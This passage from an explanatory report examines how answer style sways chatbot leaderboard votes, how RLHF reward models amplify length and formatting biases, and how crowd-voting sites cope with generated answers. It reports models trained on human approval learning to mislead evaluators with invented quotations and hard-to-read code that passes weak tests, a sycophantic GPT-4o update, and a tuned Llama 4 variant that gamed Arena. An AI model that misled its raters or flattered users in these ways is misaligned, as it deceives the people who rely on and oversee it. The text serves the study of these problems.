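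A length advantage of 0.249 is worth about 43 points on the public scale. If the model with the shorter answer were 43 points stronger, each answer would have a 50% chance of winning the vote. A style-controlled rating is meant to exclude these points, so it predicts the vote between two answers of the same length and formatting.

The correction changed the ranks of several well-known models in August 2024. Arena ranks a model by counting the others that are ahead of it by more than the margin of error, so several models can share a rank.

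| Model | All questions, before and after | Hard questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, which are smaller and cheaper versions of other models in the table, fell the most. Many users had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the corrected ranking was closer to their experience. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B had risen substantially, but in its table the model kept the same rank across all questions and rose one place on hard ones.

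A model's corrected rank depends on which style features the correction includes. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th without a correction, 14th with a correction for length alone, 8th with one for formatting alone, and 10th with one for both.

### When longer answers are better answers

The coefficients show that longer answers win more often, but not why. In an invented example, 80% of long answers and 60% of short ones are right, and voters ignore length. They pick the right answer when only one is right and choose at random otherwise. The long answer is the only right one in 32% of pairs (0.8 × 0.4), and it wins half of the 56% in which both are right or both are wrong, so it wins 60% of votes. The regression would attribute this advantage to length and take points away from models that tend to write long, correct answers.

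LMSYS acknowledged that an answer that works through a reasoning question step by step may be both longer and more likely to be right. The laboratory experiments described earlier held the content fixed and found that length alone raises readers' confidence, but they can't show how much this effect influences Arena votes.

The same difficulty appears in *Scale AI's SEAL Showdown* (2025), a report on a rival ranking. Scale AI sells data and evaluations to AI companies, so it has a reason to present its own ranking as better. The company says its voters are casual users rather than enthusiasts, although more than half have an advanced or professional degree. They vote during ordinary conversations, when the software occasionally shows them a second model's answer beside the answer from the model they are using.

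An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Most of the remaining votes would be ties. These figures don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so part of the gap may be because better models write longer answers.

Scale also found that voters preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason through a problem before answering, and Scale found that this reasoning helped on difficult questions. When Scale corrected for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second place to seventh, but the correction may have removed some of the credit it received for better answers.

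In other cases, a correction is easier to justify. Answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often reached Scale's site without the codes that produce headings and bold text. The two models tended to rank lower, and o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale corrected for formatting. Someone using o3 on a site that formats its answers properly would not have the same problem.

### Does the corrected ranking agree better with tests?

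If style mostly misleads voters, removing its influence should make a ranking agree better with tests that have known answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked this in *What Wins a Vote?*, using about 137,000 votes in French on 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. The first author works for Compar:IA.

The researchers corrected the ranking first for formatting alone, then also for answer length and features of the language such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They compared each version with results on outside benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The figures are rank correlations, so 1 would mean two rankings have the same order.

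| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Correcting for formatting gave a slightly lower correlation on all seven benchmarks in the study, including the three not shown here. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. The full correction gave a lower correlation on six of the seven.

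So the study gives no evidence that correcting for style makes the ranking more accurate, but it doesn't show that the raw ranking is better either. People on Compar:IA ask for explanations, advice and help with writing, and a model can be good at those without being good at hard mathematics. The comparison also leaves out models whose rank changed a great deal. On the site's live ranking in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, but neither had a matching score on the Epoch index.

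Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. With all the features in the model, using bold one standard deviation more than the rival answer was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, or a chance of about 53% instead of 50% for two otherwise equal answers. The increase in odds was 17% for varied vocabulary and 8% for length. LMSYS had found length much more important than bold, but the two studies scaled their measures differently. Both models also split the association with winning among features that usually appear together.

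Extra length mattered most when answers were short. Among answers of below-average length, an additional standard deviation of length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. Readers may want enough text to cover the question and care little about any beyond that, which would make much of the preference for length reasonable.

The link with bold was also much weaker when people had continued the conversation before voting. In a calculation that included only formatting, the odds were 7% higher instead of 30%. People who spend longer with two models may rely less on appearance, but users choose whether to continue, so those who do may be more careful readers or have different kinds of questions.

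### Tone and the Llama 4 episode

The four features from 2024 don't capture tone, since a warm answer and a cold one can have the same length and layout. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the correction, using one of Google's models to sort answers by tone into five groups from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other group except negative ones. Arena interprets this as a preference for emotional expression over dry, factual replies. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

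These percentages don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. Once the regression included the models and the other style features, the coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length). Emoji made almost no difference.

The tone labels also don't measure accuracy. LMArena's sample of a negative answer replies to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It complains about the wording of the question, then concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. If answers labeled negative are more often wrong, some of the apparent penalty for tone is really for errors. The correction also can't distinguish flattery from cheerfulness, because a cheerful answer would get the same label whether it corrected the user's mistake or agreed with it.

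Adding tone and emoji to the correction for style lowered the rank of a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had caused an argument earlier that month. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" in its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The version people could download was a different one.

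LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes, with the questions and answers. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". When the ordinary version joined the ranking, it came below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

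Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The rules did not forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But Meta had not explained that the results didn't apply to the free model.

The episode is strong evidence that a company can produce a version of a model that wins far more votes. It is weaker evidence that voters rewarded style over correctness, because nobody reported grading the two versions' answers for accuracy. The experimental version could also have been more helpful in some conversations.

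Arena has since tightened its rules. Under *Arena's Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score listed before a model's release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the listing until voters have tested the released version. Companies can still test several unnamed versions privately before choosing one.

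This private testing led to another dispute, which Willison (2025) describes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere had written a paper criticizing Arena. Cohere had a stake in the dispute because Arena ranks its models. One concern was that a company can test many versions and publish the score of whichever did best, which may be partly due to luck. Arena replied that the gain from luck is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive.

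Arena also argued that any larger gain has to come from substantial improvements to the model. That is true only if "improvement" means anything that voters prefer. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because of a preference the new voters share with the old ones.

### Whether voters notice errors

None of these corrections takes into account whether an answer is right. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4-Turbo and one from a weaker model. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair.

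The original voters agreed with the students 73 to 83% of the time, and the researchers took this as support for the quality of the votes. But two people who both usually prefer the stronger model will often agree even if they never notice the same strengths and errors. The last column below estimates how much agreement that shared preference alone would produce, based on how often each voter or student chose GPT-4-Turbo. The estimate is approximate because it treats every judgement as a choice between the two models.

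| Who is compared | Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and first student | Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 75% |
| Voters and second student | Llama 2 13B | 77.8% | 73% |
| The two students | Llama 2 13B | 89.8% | 79% |
| Voters and first student | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and second student | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two students | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.4% | 76% |

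In the first row, the voters and the student agreed no more often than chance would predict. Agreement was clearly above chance in some other rows, but the figures show much less about individual votes than "83% agreement" suggests. The sample is also small, and all the models date from 2023.

The voters chose GPT-4-Turbo 76 to 81% of the time, and the students chose it 83 to 89%. So both groups put the models in the same order, but the voters saw less difference between them. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

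Careless voting narrows the gap between two models but doesn't reverse their order if the mistakes are random. Suppose careful voters would choose model A over model B 80% of the time. If a third of voters choose at random instead, A still wins 70% of the votes. But if that third always pick the longer answer, and B's answers are always longer, A's share falls to 53%. If half the voters do this, A's share falls to 40% and B ranks higher.

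*Search Arena* (2025) found one such preference in more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite their sources. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. A citation lets a reader check a claim, but a voter who never opens the cited page sees only that the citation exists. The 2024 style correction doesn't count citations, so it would not adjust for this preference.

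In the same study, three experts re-judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the users 68% of the time when neither side called a tie, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers explicitly treat the winning answer as the one the user preferred, not as the correct one.

### The ranking in late 2026

Arena still ranks chatbots with the Bradley-Terry model, but it now has separate rankings for different tasks and corrects for more influences on votes. According to *Arena's Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to showing its search ranking without style control by default in August 2025, because style affects votes differently when models search the web. Arena has not published a correction for unsupported citations in that ranking.

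Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from people who were already chatting with one model. Arena turns 10% of such sessions into blind comparisons between two randomly chosen models. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been using. Arena added a term for each preference to the equation, as LMSYS had done for length. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, because being on the left can't make an answer more accurate.

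Arena also filters the votes. It limits how many times the most common questions count, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. Another filter removes people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This should catch people who click at random, but not those who prefer longer answers, because their pattern is common.

A ranking called Arena Expert uses only the 5.5% of questions that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. "Expert" describes the questions rather than the voters, who are still the people who asked them and may not be able to judge the answers.

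Arena has moved further away from votes in ranking agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, also uses signs of how the work went, such as whether users download the files, complain or ask the agent to try again. One measure counts failed commands, with a language model judging whether each failure was the agent's fault. A failed command is a problem however well the agent describes it, so this measure comes closer to testing correctness than a vote on text does.

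Some rankings no longer need new votes. In July 2026, *Arena's Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of past Arena votes. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people will prefer, so if voters favored length or unsupported citations, it can learn to reward them too.

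## Experiments that train models on human ratings

To train a model on human ratings, developers collect people's preferences and then adjust the model until its answers score better. If raters reward style more reliably than they catch errors, people's approval of the answers should rise faster than the answers' accuracy.

This can happen even if raters care more about correctness. The invented raters from earlier give a plain wrong answer 4 points and add 3 for correctness and 1 for polish. A model that writes plainly and is right half the time averages 5.5. Polishing every answer raises its average to 6.5. To gain that point through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 83% of the time, which it may not be able to achieve.

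Higher approval without higher accuracy doesn't prove that style is responsible, because answers can also become more complete or follow instructions better. Researchers therefore have to look at how the answers changed.

### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps.

1. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and record which one people preferred.
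2. They train a reward model on these choices. It gives each answer a single number, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Arena uses, so people should prefer an answer to one that scores a point lower about 73% of the time.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training usually maximises

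reward − λ × distance

where "distance" measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from where it started, and λ sets how much that counts. The penalty discourages strange or repetitive text that happens to score well.

In the third step, the reward model, not a person, scores the new answers. If it has learned that long answers usually win, the language model can earn more reward by writing more.

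### How much of the gain is length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. It used three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical Stack Exchange answers, and conversations in which a model had deliberately written one better and one worse reply.

Researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within a band have little to do with length, while the rest of the gain comes from answers moving into longer bands.

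| Source of preferences | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Model-written conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates measure how often a trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from. For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Training with this formula did about as well as training on learned preferences.

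However, OpenAI's models judged these contests in place of people, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour length. The length-only training also changed more than the length of the answers. In the experiment that used the human judgements, its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the model without that training averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The researchers suggest that the distance penalty pushed the model towards fuller descriptions, because repetitive padding would have moved it too far from its starting point. They did not grade the answers for accuracy.

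Raters had only a modest preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model could learn little from most pairs, and that its most confident predictions, including wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the reward model.

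The upvotes reflected more than a preference for length. When the researchers balanced the Stack Exchange pairs so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the resulting model wrote shorter answers (148 tokens) and beat the normally trained one in 57% of comparisons. But the reward model's accuracy at predicting votes fell from 70% to 62%. On the model-written conversations, balancing barely reduced the link between length and reward.

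### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and accuracy in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

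For the reading task, the researchers trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

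The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
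|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

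The answers to the reading questions became more persuasive partly through their content rather than their style. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently for its choice, and evaluators found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing.

The wrong programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Evaluators were misled because the programs often passed these limited tests, not because the programs were well presented.

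### The dispute over the reading task

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

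On questions with two options, the model's accuracy with the Arena-based reward was about 52% before training and 50% after, so it did no better than guessing even before training. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the original shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only the version with the Arena-based reward and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

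Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. Many chatbot users are in that position. But a model that can't see the relevant part of the passage can't become more accurate, so the experiment couldn't test whether training favours persuasion when the model could also learn to answer correctly. The rerun suggests that the model would have learned to do so in this task.

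The human results still support the narrower conclusion that arguments from a model trained to satisfy a judge who couldn't check them also misled people who had three minutes to read the passage.

The programming result is more credible. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect.

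### Copying a better model's style

A model can also pick up a popular style by imitation, without any ratings. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted. About 70 crowd workers then compared these models' answers to 255 new requests with ChatGPT's. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

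The researchers also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers.

| Training | Smaller model's score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Copying its general conversations made both models less accurate on this test, though copying its answers to similar questions helped.

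Meanwhile, the imitation models' style had become very similar to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 rated as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

The crowd workers didn't rate the answers to the factual test, so the study doesn't show how many errors they missed. They also had good reason to like the imitations, which followed instructions much better than the original models did. It is more telling that training on more ChatGPT conversations soon stopped improving the ratings and didn't improve accuracy on any of the tests. A company that looked only at the first round of ratings could have thought it had nearly matched ChatGPT.

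### A reward model trained on upvotes

Training on votes doesn't always make a reward model favour generated text. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, trained one using only upvotes on answers to 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. The model scored generated answers based on relevant sources below irrelevant human answers taken from other questions.

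A bias against generated text can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did worse than chance (50%) when both answers were generated. It scored answers based on relevant sources above those based on irrelevant sources only 30.9% of the time. On other pairs of generated answers, its ranking matched the human raters' 38.3% of the time.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the model's errors to the unfamiliar style of generated answers, noise in the votes and the lack of off-topic answers in the training data. People rarely post off-topic answers on Stack Exchange, so the model had little chance to learn that relevance matters. When the researchers added off-topic and generated answers to the training data, the model's agreement with human raters rose to 66.8%. They did not use these reward models to train a language model. The result shows that a system trained on votes can misjudge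 generated text, but it doesn't show whether the voters would have rejected that text.

Human raters in the same study often preferred generated answers. The researchers also had ChatGPT rewrite its source-based answers to include false but believable claims, which allows an unusually direct comparison between the two versions.

| Generated answer | Raters who preferred it to the most upvoted human answer |
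|---|---|
| Based on web sources | 63% |
| The same kind of answer with false claims added | 39% |

Adding false claims lowered the share of raters who preferred the generated answers by 24 percentage points, so many of the raters must have noticed that something was wrong. When they compared the generated answers directly, 74.5% preferred the one without the added false claims. Correctness clearly mattered to these raters, whose instructions listed truthfulness among the things to consider. But about four in ten still chose a deliberately falsified answer over the human answer that Stack Exchange users had liked most. Some of the human answers may also have been wrong or incomplete, since the researchers didn't check them.

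### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI saw the effect of user ratings on a widely used model in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

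The update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also said user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A thumbs-up, like a vote on Chatbot Arena, comes from the person who asked the question, and no other reader can correct it. That person may have tried the advice, or may just have liked that the answer agreed with them.

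More user feedback didn't reveal the new model's sycophancy before release. A small share of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

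The episode is weaker evidence about accuracy. OpenAI published no error rates for the two versions, and agreeing with a bad plan is a fault of content as well as tone. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't report testing the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It described its account of the cause as an early assessment.

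### Reward models that can tell style from correctness

Researchers now have a standard way to test whether a reward model confuses style with correctness. *RM-Bench*, a 2025 set of test questions, has a right and a wrong answer to each question, both written in three increasingly elaborate styles. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains how this gives nine pairings, which fall into three groups:

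- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- Normal: the styles match.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A reward model that judged only style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong, while one that judged only correctness would be equally accurate on all three groups.

Many reward models score close to chance on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer looks better, according to *SteerRM* (2026). If they do much better on the normal pairs, they can recognise right answers but lose much of that ability when style favours the wrong one. Simple features of style can also mislead them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five biases, including preferences for more paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks.

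Attempts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with either a short correct answer (171 words on average) or a padded version of that correct answer (477 words). An older model could barely tell right from wrong when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded.

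All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this kind of doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such scores would reward it for not expressing uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, before it calculates the reward. The researchers subtracted the average list for short correct answers from the average for long ones, which gave a direction, *p*, that represents length. They then removed that direction from each new answer:

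new *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

Here *p* · *h* measures how far the answer's list points in the length direction. The correction narrowed the gap between short and long answers without making the models noticeably worse at their main task, and the same method worked for expressions of doubt. It did not work well for sycophancy or for preferences for a particular language model's style, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction. The problem remains open, and *RightDiff* (2026), published in November, still uses *RM-Bench* to test a new kind of reward model.

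### Rewarding answers that pass a check

Another approach is to reward answers for being correct rather than for how much people are predicted to like them. Wen and colleagues tried this as a check on their main experiment. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy rose in both tasks, and evaluators approved wrong answers far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards.

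When models were trained for correctness alone, evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the model's explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A voter might have passed over a correct answer because its explanation was poor. Such training can therefore make answers more accurate without making them more useful to a reader who needs to understand them.

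The method also depends on how thorough the check is. In the programming task, training a model to pass two easy tests produced wrong programs that fooled people, while training it to pass the full set produced more correct ones. Much of the advice on question-and-answer sites has no such set of tests. OpenAI lists both whether answers are correct and whether users like them among the things it considers in training.

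## Quality control by crowds when every answer reads well

Without a set of tests, a site has to rely on its readers, usually hoping that enough votes will cancel out individual mistakes. The mathematical case for this hope is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is right. Suppose the voters are equally accurate and vote independently, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If each voter is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

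If 25 people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that a majority (at least 13) is right is about 85%. If each is right only 45% of the time, that chance falls to about 31%.

| How often each voter is right | 1 voter | 25 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 85% | 98% |
| 45% on every question | 45% | 31% | 16% |
| 75% on half the questions, 45% on the other half | 60% | 65% | 58% |

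The bottom row describes voters who all prefer polished writing. On half the questions, the right answer is also the better written one, and each voter picks it 75% of the time. On the other half, the wrong answer is better written, and each voter picks the right one only 45% of the time. A single voter is still right 60% of the time, but 25 voters do little better than one, and 101 do worse. A very large crowd would be right on only half the questions, because it would always choose the better written answer.

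This can happen even when the voters' mistakes are weakly linked. In this example, the correlation between two voters' results on the same question is only about 0.09. On a live site, voters also see the current score and tend to start with the top answer, which links their votes further.

### When checking takes longer than writing

More votes also take more of people's time. One user who replied to the ban announcement on Stack Overflow's discussion board pointed out that a chatbot answer takes a few seconds to create, while the asker and other readers each need minutes to check whether it works.

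Suppose one reviewer is always on duty and takes five minutes on average to check an answer. The reviewer can check 12 answers an hour and falls behind if people post more than that. Delays begin before that point because answers arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and checking times both vary at random, the average number of hours from posting to the end of the check is 1 ÷ (12 − answers posted per hour).

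| Answers posted per hour | Average time from posting to the end of the check |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour |
| 11.9 | 10 hours |
| 12 or more | Keeps growing |

Someone who generates and pastes an answer every 30 seconds posts 120 an hour, and keeping up would take more than ten reviewers. If the site wants three people to check each answer, each reviewer's work covers only four answers an hour. Following the jury theorem by collecting more votes per answer therefore makes the queue longer.

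A site that checked only widely read answers would miss errors on obscure questions. In Kabir and colleagues' study, ChatGPT got those questions wrong most often.

### Waiting times, rules and labels

A site can shorten the queue by slowing down posting. Within days of its ban, Stack Overflow raised the minimum wait between answers from 3 minutes to 30 for users with fewer than 125 reputation points. That cut a new user's maximum from 20 answers an hour to two. In the example, one new user could have overwhelmed the reviewer under the old limit, but it would take six posting non-stop under the new one.

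The user who had complained about checking times wanted people with little reputation to wait at least an hour between answers. Others objected that a wait doesn't make anyone check an answer, and that it punishes honest contributors. One expert said they could write several good answers in an hour and might not be free in the next one. Another user suggested a daily limit, which would allow a burst of good answers while restricting the total.

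The longer wait also did not affect established accounts. One commenter described people who had posted only a few answers in years and were now posting more than 50 in less than a day. The wait and the ban began at almost the same time, so the site's later records can't show how much the wait helped.

Communities can also write their own rules about generated text. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) found that only 1.2% of a large sample of English-language Reddit communities had a rule about AI in November 2024. The number with such a rule had more than doubled since July 2023, and 17% of the largest 1% of communities had one. The rules most often cited concerns about quality and authenticity, and more of them covered images than text. The study did not measure the rules' effects.

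Some of these rules require people to disclose that they used AI. Volunteers on a Python forum debated disclosure in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, where many participants wanted a ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it. One had just wrongly accused a Stack Overflow contributor of using AI. An OpenAI employee said that most of the strange code people had shown them as ChatGPT's work came from elsewhere. Another participant suggested asking people whether they had written the code or copied it, which would be useful to know even if no chatbot was involved.

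A label gives the source of an answer, not its accuracy. Readers could use it to decide how carefully to check, if they knew roughly how often such answers are wrong. But if they vote down everything with a label, people who disclose the source will end up with fewer points than those who don't.

### Improving the votes

If a site knew how often each voter was right, it could do better than counting all votes equally. For independent voters, the best weight is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a passer-by who is right 55% of the time gets 0.20, so the expert's vote counts as much as about 11 passers-by's votes. Someone who is right half the time gets zero weight, and someone who is right 45% of the time gets a slightly negative weight, because going against their vote is a little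 better than guessing.

Finding out *p* is difficult. Weighting votes by reputation instead would give extra influence to people who are good at pleasing voters, because users earn most of their reputation from votes. Reputation is also a poor guide to accuracy in a particular subject, as Fischer and colleagues found when they checked the security of code by users with high reputations.

A site could instead measure voters' accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers. Each voter would have to answer many of them, because the margin of error for someone who is right 60% of the time is about 21 percentage points after 20 questions and still about 10 after 100. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and the wrong answer should have the better style in some of the pairs, as in the *RM-Bench* tests for reward models. Otherwise a voter who judges only style could get a perfect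 score. The site would also have to keep planted errors off its public pages, where someone might act on them.

Asking about correctness separately from readability adds almost no work, but it can't help voters who haven't noticed the error, and it helped Wu and Aji's crowd only a little. Hosking and colleagues had more success when they told raters to look for errors first. That suggests asking about correctness before the vote, when the question can still change how someone reads.

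Making voters test an answer should help more, although it takes longer. Suppose a quick vote takes 30 seconds and is right 55% of the time, while a vote after a five-minute test is right 80% of the time. Eleven quick votes take slightly longer than one test, and their majority is right only 63% of the time. Matching the single test would take about 71 quick votes, or 35 minutes of people's time. If quick voters tend to favor the same polished writing, they would need even more votes, or might never match it.

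The gain depends on the test. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved many wrong programs even though they could run them, and insecure code can pass ordinary tests. A site that required a test would also lose the votes of people who have no time for one or are reading on a phone. It could instead show how many people report having tried an answer next to the ordinary score, though people could report tests they hadn't done.

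### How Community Notes counts votes

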